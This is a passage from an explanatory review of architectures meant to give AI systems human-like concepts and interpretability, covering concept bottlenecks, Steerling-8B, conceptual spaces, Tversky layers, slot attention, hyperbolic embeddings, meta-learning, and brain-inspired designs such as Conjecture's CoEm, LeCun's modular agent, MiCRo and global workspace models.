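| film reviews (SST2) | 208 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| business reviews (Yelp) | 248 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| news topics (AG News) | 216 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 476 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The bottleneck almost matched the ordinary model, but only after automatic concept correction, which sets a concept's label to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the one for which ChatGPT proposed the concept. For example, if a negative review praises the food, the label for "amazing flavours" becomes zero. The corrected labels therefore contain information about the correct class, and a unit trained on them learns partly whether the review is positive. This built-in leakage may account for much of the improvement.

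Even so, the units seem to have kept some of their meaning. In one example, the model classified a review as negative because the customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the units for "amazing flavours" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the classification became positive. Switching off the same unit across the test set turned 2,726 negative predictions positive, and another language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about prices. In the rest, either that model missed the complaint or the unit was responding to something else. People also rated how well each unit's name matched the texts that most activated it, and the average was 4.12 out of 5.

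Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts covers everything a writer might need. Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a bottleneck of named concepts and an unlabelled side layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict the named concepts from the side layer, and trained the side layer to make those predictions fail. This made the named units much more effective as controls. When the researchers turned up the unit for a news topic, the model wrote about that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this training. The side layer could still have encoded the named concepts in a nonlinear form that a linear classifier would miss.

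The generating models had far fewer concepts than the classifiers, because Sun and colleagues used the datasets' own categories, such as sports and business news. The text was also less fluent with the bottleneck on three of the four datasets, as measured by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. On Yelp, perplexity was 13.03 with the bottleneck and 6.62 without. Sun and colleagues consider such differences small, because disjointed text can reach 500, but nearly doubling perplexity is still a real loss of fluency. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds that these models remain tied to particular tasks and rely on an external language model for their concepts.

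### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to a general language model from the start of its training. It released the eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, on 23 February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any word it generates to its input, to human concepts and to its training data. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it learns to fill in masked words. Its concept module sits between the main network and the final layer that scores possible words.

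Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains where the labels came from. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used an existing language model to tag each one. Software grouped about 14 million different tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad ones such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. Another model then learned to label the rest of the training text. Apart from small samples that people rated, the labels therefore reflect how language models interpret these concepts.

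The module scores each possible word by adding contributions from named concepts, unnamed units and a leftover term called the residual. Suppose "goal" gets 2.0 from "football", 0.5 from "excitement", 1.0 from unnamed units and 0.5 from the residual, for a total of 4.0. Switching off "football" lowers the score to exactly 2.0. But the named concepts supply only 2.5 of the 4.0, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates their role when it describes the module as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

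By Guide Labs' own figures, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept module from the effect of training with less computing power. Guide Labs' report also includes a better test, which compares models with and without the module, trained with the same amount of computing power. The module reduced performance only slightly, the loss did not grow with scale, and measures of interpretability improved. These results are impressive if they hold up, but no independent test of them seems to have appeared. Guide Labs published the model without its training code, so outsiders can examine the model more easily than they can check how it was trained.

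In the forum discussion *Steerling-8B*, an outside reader objected that training a model's internal units to match labels could make it look interpretable while the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The additive design partly answers this, because a concept's contribution is part of the word's score, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept's name is accurate. Guide Labs acknowledge this risk in the technical report, giving the hypothetical example of a unit named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, and they include training losses meant to counteract such leakage. The module also explains only the last step. It can show that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not why the main network made "football" as active as it did.

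### When a "concept" is a sentence

Meta's Large Concept Model treats each sentence as one concept and, despite its name, has no units for human concepts (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024, *Large Concept Models*). An existing encoder, SONAR, turns each sentence of a text into a vector. The model predicts the next sentence's vector, and a decoder turns that vector back into words. Meta built versions with 1.6 billion and 7 billion parameters.

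Barrault and colleagues want a model to plan as people do, at the level of ideas. Someone who gives the same talk twice, for example, may change every sentence but keep the ideas in the same order. SONAR covers 200 written languages and places translations of a sentence close together, so the model can work regardless of the text's language. Barrault and colleagues report that the model outperformed existing models of the same size on languages it had not been trained on.

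This system treats "The robin sat on the fence" as one concept and "The robin flew away" as another, whereas a person uses the same concept of a robin in any number of sentences. No unit in the system stands for "robin" or "bird", and nobody has labelled the dimensions of its vectors. The vectors may well reflect what robins have in common, but researchers would have to look for that with probes, as in any other model.

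Later work has extended the approach without changing this. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) connects images and video to the SONAR space. *SONAR-LLM* keeps the sentence vectors but trains the model on words again. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), the "concept level" is a shortened version of the text in which one position replaces several word fragments. These designs may improve language models, but they should not count as evidence for or against giving models human concepts.

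### Using a concept, and completing the list

Even a unit that accurately represents the concept it is named for may play a different role in the model than the concept plays in human thinking. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that uses swelling to grade arthritis. Lowering the swelling score would lower the grade because the model uses swelling only as a sign of arthritis, but a doctor knows that reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the disease. A causal test like those described earlier can show that the grade depends on the unit, but not that the model would make the doctor's other inferences. An ordinary bottleneck also has no built-in connections between its units, so it could score a picture as certainly a robin and probably not a bird unless the designer adds a rule against it.

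The list of concepts can also be incomplete. If a knee X-ray shows a tumour and none of the ten concepts covers tumours, a strict bottleneck cannot report it. A leaky one might raise the grade, but would appear to do so because of bone spurs. A side channel could raise the grade with no explanation. Steerling-8B has 33,000 named concepts, but Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands more that nobody had trained it to learn, including British spelling, the word "you" across six languages, and broken text encoding. Someone had to find and name these after training, work that the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary.

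The approach therefore works best where experts already agree on a list of concepts and can check each one. Koh and colleagues recommend it for medicine partly because doctors define many conditions by standard signs. Nobody has a comparable checklist for well-being or for keeping a promise. A designer could still train a unit with either name, but would have to choose whose examples to use and would have no agreed signs for checking the result.

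## Can an architecture reproduce the way human concepts are organised?

A concept bottleneck requires someone to list the concepts. Designers could instead let the network learn its own concepts and try to make it organise them as people do.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argued that the neural networks of the time lacked several ingredients of human thought. Even infants know that objects are solid and persist over time, and that other people have goals and beliefs. People also learn by building models of what causes what. They make new concepts by combining parts of old ones (compositionality), and they get better at learning with practice. Lake and colleagues left open whether designers should build these abilities in or let networks learn them.

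*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* uses the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN practised for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two. A later version eventually reached 83% of the professional's score, but less than 3.5% after two hours of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert for two minutes and matched the professional within 20 minutes of play. People can also switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or only just beating a friend, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

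Later systems have made much of this out of date. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, including Frostbite, although its training involved far more play than any person's practice. A year later, EfficientZero scored higher than humans on average across 26 games after two hours of play on each, though not on every game. Users can now give a language model a new goal in a sentence. In 2023, Lake himself and Marco Baroni reported that a network could learn to combine words in new ways much as people do, if it was trained on many small tasks.

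A reviewer objected that the Frostbite comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. Language models also learn a great deal from text before they attempt a new task. So Lake and colleagues seem to have been right that prior knowledge matters, but developers have not had to specify its structure.

Their claims about physics and psychology have held up better. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes three of the Frostbite paper's four authors, gave 50 language models 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning. For each experiment, it squared the correlation between a model's average answers and people's.

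| Material | Best model | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| pictures | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| videos | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Noisy data can't explain the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers scored 0.84 against the original ones, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62. Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, averaging 0.33 for pictures and 0.24 for videos. Some of this may come from difficulty following a moving scene. On the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini scored 73% and people 79%, which is not a significant difference, so a poor match with people doesn't mean that a model reasons badly. The newest of the 50 models dates from April 2026, so later ones may do better.

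### Concepts as regions of a space

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts are regions of a space whose dimensions people can interpret. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives temperature, hue and pitch as examples. The dimensions form groups called domains, such as colour, shape and taste. "Red" is a region of the colour domain. "Apple" combines regions for red, round and sweet with weights for how much each domain matters and information about which properties go together.

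Gärdenfors also requires the regions to be convex, which means that anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance (*From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, 2024). His reasons, according to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), are experiments on how people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions. The requirement excludes some odd concepts. The invented network from the start of the report has no convex region for "bird", because the bat lies on the line between the robin and the penguin. Convexity also excludes "grue". A green emerald examined ten days before the critical date and a blue one examined two days after it are both grue, but the point halfway between them is a turquoise emerald examined four days before the date, which isn't grue.

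Convexity fits well with prototypes. If people assign each thing to the nearest prototype, measured in a straight line, every category is convex. But *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) argues that convexity prevents a space from representing correlations between domains, such as age and height. The problem arises if the distance between two things is the sum of their distances in each domain. Suppose the concept "child" includes a two-year-old who is 85 cm tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150 cm tall. A two-year-old who is 150 cm tall differs from the first child only in height and from the second only in age. These two differences add up to the distance between the first two children, so the 150 cm two-year-old counts as between them, and a convex "child" concept must include that child too.

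The paper proposes star-shaped regions instead. A star-shaped region has a centre, such as a seven-year-old who is 120 cm tall, and includes everything between that centre and each member. The giant toddler isn't between the centre and either child, so the concept can exclude it.

A system also has to learn the space. Researchers often ask people to rate how different pairs of things are, then use multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into positions in the space. To add a new object, they have to collect more ratings and run the calculation again. A neural network can place new pictures in the space without more ratings, which is one reason to combine the two methods. *The Conceptual VAE* describes a network that learns such a space from simple pictures of coloured shapes and the names of their properties. This is a long way from learning everyday concepts such as a promise, because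 a designer can't list a promise's domains as they can for a coloured shape.

Convexity alone is also easy for a network to achieve. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest sum. This makes the boundaries between categories in that layer straight, so every region is convex. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) examines convexity in deep networks. Even with convex regions, an ordinary network lacks a small set of dimensions that people can interpret.

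### Similarity that depends on direction

Gärdenfors's spaces treat similarity as closeness, so a robin is exactly as similar to a penguin as a penguin is to a robin. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity doesn't work this way. People say that a son resembles his father, but seldom that a father resembles his son. Tversky treated each thing as a set of features and defined the similarity of *a* to *b* as

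*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ · *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α · *f*(*A* − *B*) − β · *f*(*B* − *A*)

The three terms measure the features that *a* and *b* share, the features that only *a* has, and the features that only *b* has. The weights θ, α and β set how much each term matters. If α is larger than β, features that only *a* has reduce similarity more than features that only *b* has.

On a conference poster, Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026) use the example of Canada and the United States. Suppose someone knows six facts about Canada and ten about the United States, and four of these facts apply to both countries. Let θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

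| Comparison | Shared | Only the first has | Only the second has | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada to the United States | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4 |
| the United States to Canada | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Canada is therefore more similar to the United States than the United States is to Canada. A dot product would give the same similarity in both directions.

Standard training can't use sets directly, because it adjusts a network in small steps and a thing either belongs to a set or doesn't. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) solves this by making each feature a vector that the network learns. A thing has a feature if its dot product with the feature's vector is positive, and a larger dot product means it has the feature more strongly. The paper's new layer uses Tversky's formula to compare its input with learned prototypes, whereas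 an ordinary layer would use dot products.

They first replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and tested it on photographs of birds. When they trained only the last layer, the new layer raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.9%. When they started from a pretrained network and trained all of it, accuracy hardly changed (83.6% and 83.7%). The new layer had more parameters than the old one and can compute functions that a single ordinary layer can't, such as "one or the other but not both", so some of the gain may come from its flexibility rather than from its resemblance to human judgement.

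They then changed GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and trained it on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The table gives perplexity (lower is better).

| Starting point | Prototypes shared with the word vectors? | Ordinary | Tversky | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained | yes | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |
| pretrained | no | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| from scratch | yes | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |
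| from scratch | no | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |

The Tversky models did better than the ordinary ones in three of the four settings, but an ordinary model had the best score overall. That comparison slightly favours the ordinary model, because its last layer was already trained, while the Tversky layer started from random values.

These experiments measure accuracy and perplexity, not agreement with people's similarity judgements. The closest evidence of such agreement is that α was usually larger than β in the trained networks, as Tversky's theory predicts. Language models may also need the new layer less than the argument implies. Their attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the others, apply different matrices to the two words before taking the dot product. Swapping the words therefore usually changes the score, so these models can already represent one-way relations.

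### Dividing a scene into objects

A network normally uses a single set of numbers to represent a whole scene, such as a picture of a red ball and a blue brick. Those numbers may record red, blue, ball and brick without making clear which colour belongs to which shape. Object-centric models address this by giving each object its own vector. This also fits Lake and colleagues' idea that infants see the world as made of separate, lasting things.

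The best-known method is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network first turns patches of the picture into vectors. It then divides each patch among a fixed number of "slots", vectors that start out random, according to how well the patch matches each slot. Suppose a patch of the ball matches the first slot with a score of 2 and the second with a score of 0. The softmax formula gives 88% of the patch to the first slot and 12% to the second. If a patch of the brick has the opposite scores, the first slot moves towards a mixture that is 88% ball and the second towards one that is 88% brick. The scores are then further apart in the next round, and after a few rounds each slot holds mostly one object. The network learns by rebuilding the picture from its slots, without anyone labelling the objects.

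Locatello and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. A model trained on scenes with up to six objects could also separate the objects in more crowded scenes when given more slots. Photographs are harder because a single object, such as a striped shirt, can have many colours. Later researchers had more success when the network reconstructed another vision model's representation of a photograph instead of the photograph's pixels.

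The number of slots also affects what counts as an object. With few slots a bicycle may be one object, and with more it may become two wheels and a frame. People switch between these views depending on whether they want to ride the bicycle or repair it. Even a perfect division into objects doesn't show how the model categorises them, such as whether it groups a penguin with robins or with seals.

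### More room for hierarchies

Hierarchies pose a different problem because the number of categories can grow too fast for the space available on a flat surface. If every category splits into two, there are 1,024 categories after ten levels and about a million after twenty. Placing them one unit apart around a circle on a flat surface requires a radius of about 163 units for the tenth level and about 167,000 for the twentieth.

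Hyperbolic space has more room because a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius *r*. It is 2π · sinh(*r*), compared with 2π*r* on a flat surface. A radius of 5.8 is enough for the 1,024 points and 12.7 for the million, so each further level adds only about 0.7. General categories such as "animal" can sit near the centre, with narrower ones further out. The shortest route between two distant points also bends towards the centre, much as the route from "robin" to "trout" in a tree of categories goes up through "animal" and back down.

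In 2017, Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela used hyperbolic space to represent the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a dictionary-like database that records, for example, that a robin is a kind of bird. Five hyperbolic dimensions reproduced the hierarchy's links far better than 200 ordinary ones. The experiment shows that hyperbolic space can hold a hierarchy lexicographers had already built, but not that a network would find the same hierarchy as people.

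Human concepts also don't form a neat tree. A penguin is a bird, but it is also a swimmer and a zoo animal. Hyperbolic space doesn't by itself make "bird" more basic than "animal" or "sparrow", or a robin more typical than a penguin. Hyperbolic space helps most when a model has few dimensions. In a space with 1,000 ordinary dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so large models already have plenty of room. AligNet improved the hierarchy in ordinary networks through training alone.

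### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton would expect all four designs to lose to general methods that use more computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into AI systems, gained at first, and then fallen behind such methods. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Built-in knowledge helps while computation is scarce, but it tends to make a system worse at using additional computation.

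He specifically warns against simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, because the world is too complex for them. Slot attention builds in objects, and conceptual spaces build in a simple geometry. Wu and colleagues' results partly support his view. Among models with published weights, larger ones matched people better on text, pictures and video, and the effect remained after they controlled for release date, but Studdiford and colleagues found no separate effect of size after controlling for more properties. The match with people has also improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that training suits subjects where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for a judgement about blame.

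Sutton's examples also concern performance. A chess program succeeds if it wins, whether or not it uses the concepts human players use. Someone who wants a system to have human concepts so that users can understand it might accept some loss of performance, just as Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models lost some accuracy in classifying birds. Sutton's lesson would still matter, because developers are unlikely to use a design that falls further behind other designs as models grow.

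Sutton accepts some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole picture. He also wants designers to build in "meta-methods" for discovering structure, which allows for a system that learns to organise its concepts as people do.

### Learning to learn

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tested one such method, meta-learning. They suggest that people's representations are structured as they are because people constantly face new tasks. For example, a painter may need to know an apple's colour, while someone hungry needs to know that it is a fruit. Meta-learning similarly trains a network on many different tasks, each of which it must work out from a few examples.

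The tasks came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which respond to any one picture. Applied to CLIP, it produced 7,251 features for training, including ones for small animals and for things made of fabric, and each feature became a task. The network being trained received up to 120 pictures in a row and had to classify each as an example or not, with the right answer given only after each response. After a hamster (yes), a teapot (no) and a wren (yes), it might infer that the task was small animals.

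Demircan and colleagues passed each picture through one of four existing vision models, which they left unchanged, and then through a matrix of weights. A small transformer used the results to work out the task. After training, they discarded the transformer and kept the matrix. The new representation is therefore a reweighted and remixed version of the old one, as in gLocal, but the training used no human similarity judgements.

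The table compares how well the old and new representations predicted individual people's choices. It shows the probability that the new representation explained those choices better across participants.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| odd one out, THINGS | 12,340 | above 0.99 for all four models |
| odd one out, Levels | 448 | above 0.99, except 0.62 for CLIP within categories |
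| learning a category by trial and error | 91 | 0.94 for SigLIP2, above 0.99 for the others |
| learning which objects bring rewards | 82 | at least 0.99 for two models, 0.55 for SigLIP2 and 0.51 for CLIP |

These figures show how certain the improvement is, not how large. For size, Demircan and colleagues use a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

*R*² = 1 − (model's loss / loss from guessing)

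The loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gives to the person's choice. A model that always gave that choice a probability of 0.5 in an odd-one-out task would score 1 − 0.69/1.10, or 0.37. Even an ideal model would score well below 1 on THINGS because of the noise ceiling.

The new representations also predicted brain activity better in regions that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes, although only three people were scanned.

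Demircan and colleagues also tried to find out what caused the improvement. They trained a second network on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. This network matched people less well in most comparisons, which is good evidence that learning to learn matters as well as exposure to the tasks. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, made little difference in most cases. That agrees with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that a vision model's training objective matters more than its architecture.

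Tasks built from CLIP's raw activity, or from earlier-layer features such as textures, produced a weaker match with people's behaviour. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the tasks must involve distinct, high-level concepts. But only 768 tasks came from raw activity and 499 from earlier-layer features, so the smaller number of tasks could explain part of the difference.

Human concepts also entered the training indirectly, through the captions that CLIP learned from. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks inherit CLIP's biases. A stronger test would take the tasks from a system trained without human language, such as a robot that learned by handling objects.

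### Cost and scale

Researchers have tested these designs at very different sizes, and mostly on different problems.

| Design | Example of a test | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| conceptual spaces | simple pictures of coloured shapes | the domains, and names or ratings |
| Tversky layers | GPT-2 small, with 81 to 176 million parameters | the number of features |
| slot attention | computer-generated scenes, later photographs | the number of slots |
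| hyperbolic space | WordNet's nouns, later language models | the curvature, or a way to learn it |
| meta-learning | 118,287 photographs and four existing vision models | thousands of tasks |

Meta-learning seems to need the least computation to add to an existing model. For three of the four vision models, the matrix has only about 590,000 weights, and Demircan and colleagues trained it on four graphics processors. Tversky layers can reduce the number of parameters without reducing computation. GPT-2 small normally compares 768 numbers to score each possible next word, but the smallest Tversky version has 8,192 features to compare. Hyperbolic models replace simple additions with more complicated formulas, and rounding errors grow far from the centre, where the narrowest categories are.

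None of the four architectures appears to have been demonstrated at the scale of current language models. Hyperbolic space has probably come closest with HELM, a 2025 family of language models with up to about a billion parameters. Llama 3 70B has about 70 times as many. Meta-learning has not been shown to make concepts more human-like at that scale either, although language models learn new tasks from examples in their prompts. Steerling-8B, which has a layer of named concepts, is larger than any of these models, but the layer labels concepts without imposing a geometry on them.

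A convincing test would involve training pairs of language models at several sizes. Each pair would have one ordinary model and one with the new design, trained with the same data and computing power. Researchers could then compare the models' judgements of similarity and typicality with people's. If the new design's advantage shrank as the models grew, Sutton's argument would apply to human-like concepts as well as to chess.

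## Can a whole system be organised like a human mind?

The four architectures above change how a network arranges its concepts. Other researchers want to build systems that divide work among their parts as the human mind does. These systems needn't share people's concepts, but their parts have to exchange information, and people can follow the exchange more easily if it uses concepts they know.

### Cognitive Emulation

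*Cognitive Emulation*, a 2023 proposal from the London AI safety company Conjecture, describes systems called CoEms that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A CoEm would reproduce the steps of human reasoning, in neural networks or ordinary code, without simulating neurons. People would trust it because they could follow those steps. Nobody would understand a physical emulation, which would copy a particular person's brain, so people's trust in it would rest on their trust in the copying.

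Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why. That covers most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. The designers of a CoEm would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors but lets programmers mark a passage as "unsafe" when they need to go beyond those protections, so they know where to look first if a memory error occurs.

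Suppose a company wanted a CoEm to approve travel expenses. A neural network could read the handwriting on the receipts, and ordinary code could add up the amounts and compare the total with the limit. Only the reading would be Magic, and an auditor could check it against the receipts. A legal dispute is much harder to divide this way, because nobody can write down how a good lawyer notices which precedent matters.

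A CoEm should also stay within human capabilities, so that when it fails, it fails roughly as a person would. People designed laws and institutions around human limits. Conjecture's test is whether CoEms could replace the people in any organisation without drastically changing how it behaves. Like workers, CoEms would take on different tasks, but Conjecture thinks designers could leave out most human emotions and desires. It hopes to use CoEms to speed up research on aligning more powerful systems. It concedes that this route to advanced AI is slower and doesn't protect against malicious users.

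Readers objected at once that the proposal didn't explain how to build any of this. Conjecture had withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful systems. One reader called the post a list of desirable properties rather than a research agenda. Another asked whether a CoEm could compete with ordinary deep learning and, if not, whether the plan relied on lawmakers banning the alternatives. A third thought the project had started years too late. Someone defended the proposal by arguing that an approach unlike the others is worth trying because hardly anyone knows how to align AI.

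In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software, still aiming to build AI from parts that people can write and inspect. Conjecture doesn't appear to have released a system that meets the 2023 conditions, or any measurements of one. Until it does, nobody can say how much performance a CoEm would lose, or whether its designers could keep it within human limits.

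### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a more specific design in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent plans by imagining what its actions would lead to. A perception module turns the input from its sensors into a representation, *s*₀. An actor proposes a series of actions, *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. A world model predicts the state that would follow each one, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The actor then looks for the actions that minimise

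Σ *C*(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ₊₁ = world model(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The cost *C* has two parts. The first, the intrinsic cost, is fixed in advance and works like pain or hunger. The second, a trainable critic, estimates future intrinsic cost beyond the agent's planning horizon. The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun wants the world model to predict representations instead of pixels. A model that had to predict every pixel of a street would have to predict how each leaf will move. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the model can leave out the leaves and predict where the cars will go. Training therefore affects which distinctions the model keeps, but it doesn't require them to match the distinctions people make.

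The fullest test so far is probably V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and adapted to control a robot arm.

| Module | Job in LeCun's design | Counterpart in the robot system |
|---|---|---|
| perception | represent the current state | a network trained on over a million hours of video |
| world model | predict the results of actions | a network trained on about 62 hours of robot video |
| cost | score predicted states | distance from a picture of the goal |
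| actor | choose actions | a search over possible movements |
| short-term memory | store states and their costs | no separate module |
| configurator | adjust the other modules to the task | none |

Meta reported that the arm picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that a system can plan with predicted representations, but much weaker evidence for the design as a whole, because people gave the robot pictures of the intermediate goals for tasks with several stages. LeCun wants the configurator to do that work, but his paper leaves open how it would learn to.

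LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop world models. In 2026 he and his colleagues described LeWorldModel, a small system that learns perception and prediction together from raw video. No published system appears to combine all six modules.

### Inborn drives and learned concepts

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is mainly concerned with what the cost module should contain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he asks how to make a system safe if somebody works out the brain's main learning methods and uses them to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem,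 contains inborn drives and trains the learning subsystem with signals such as pain and hunger.

Engineers could copy the learning subsystem and give it quite different drives. The resulting system might form an accurate concept of suffering and be indifferent to it, so Byrnes doesn't assume that a brain-like system would be safe. He has criticised LeCun's design because it doesn't specify an intrinsic cost that would reliably lead to good behaviour.

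Byrnes also points out that evolution had to solve a version of the ontology identification problem. Genes can connect a sweet taste to a feeling of reward, because the taste arrives along a known nerve. They can't specify which cells will represent "my friend is unhappy", because a child learns that concept after birth. Yet most people do respond to a friend's unhappiness. In 2024 Byrnes published a tentative account of how the steering subsystem might produce this response. If he is right, designers could perhaps use the same method to make a system care about something it has learned to represent. The account is still a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody appears to have tested it in an AI system.

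### Experts modelled on brain networks

People use different brain networks to understand a sentence and to reason about what it describes. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models would need a similar division to use language successfully in real life, and suggested that designers could encourage it through a model's architecture.

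In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind, called MiCRo, by giving each layer of an existing language model four modules, or experts. The Language, Logic and Social experts correspond to brain networks for language, difficult reasoning and understanding other people. The World expert corresponds to a network active when people remember or imagine events. In each layer, a router selects the expert that processes each word or word fragment.

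AlKhamissi and colleagues first trained the experts on 3,055 examples chosen to give each one its speciality. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on a much larger set of instructions. The experts kept their specialities in this last stage, even though the researchers no longer controlled which expert handled what.

Removing an expert shows what the model uses it for. Without the Logic expert, scores on two mathematics tests fell sharply. Without the Social expert, they rose slightly, perhaps because the router had sometimes sent mathematical text to it by mistake. Without the Language expert, scores on every test fell, usually to the level of guessing. Other tasks needed more than one expert. For instance, removing the World expert also hurt performance on social questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

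AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in people. The language test mostly picked out units in the Language expert, and the test for difficult reasoning mostly picked out units in the Logic expert. The test for understanding other minds did not pick out the Social expert, but that test had only ten pairs of examples, compared with 240 for language, so the failure may be due more to the test than to the expert.

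The conference version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), covers models with one billion and three billion parameters and adds a comparison with human behaviour. On ten measures from classic psychology experiments, such as willingness to take risks, the MiCRo models behaved more like people, on average, than ordinary models or models with four general-purpose experts. They also matched or beat both on reasoning tests. Some of the best scores come from removing the expert whose removal improved the score most, which favours MiCRo in comparisons with ordinary models, since they have no experts to remove.

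These models are small, but MiCRo has been built and measured, unlike a CoEm. The results don't show that the brain's division is the best one to copy. Each expert was trained in its field, so it isn't surprising that removing the Logic expert damages performance in mathematics. The MiCRo paper says the method could instead divide a model by technical subject or by language. Comparing MiCRo with a model whose four experts were trained on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and cookery would be fairer than comparing it with one whose experts have no speciality.

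### Modules that share a workspace

MiCRo's router selects which part of the system handles the work, but a mind also has to combine the results. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can read it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that on this theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. Engineers can use the design without settling the dispute over whether that is all there is to consciousness.

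Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2017 that a network should use attention to select a few elements from its large internal state and reason with those. In 2021 Anirudh Goyal, Bengio and colleagues built a version with several modules. At each step, the modules compete to write to a small shared memory, then all read from it. If 20 modules each sent information directly to all the others, they would need 380 one-way connections. With four shared slots, they need 80 for writing and 80 for reading. The small shared memory also pushes the modules towards a common format, because each module must be able to use what the others write. Goyal and colleagues reported better results on several small problems, such as answering questions about relations between simple shapes. These results do not show that a general-purpose language model needs a workspace module.

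### A workspace nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in existing models from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Researchers who study human consciousness often test whether someone is aware of something by asking them to report it, so Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for internal representations that a model could put into words.

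Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a model's internal vector at one layer affects what the model writes, then or later. For each layer *l* they calculated
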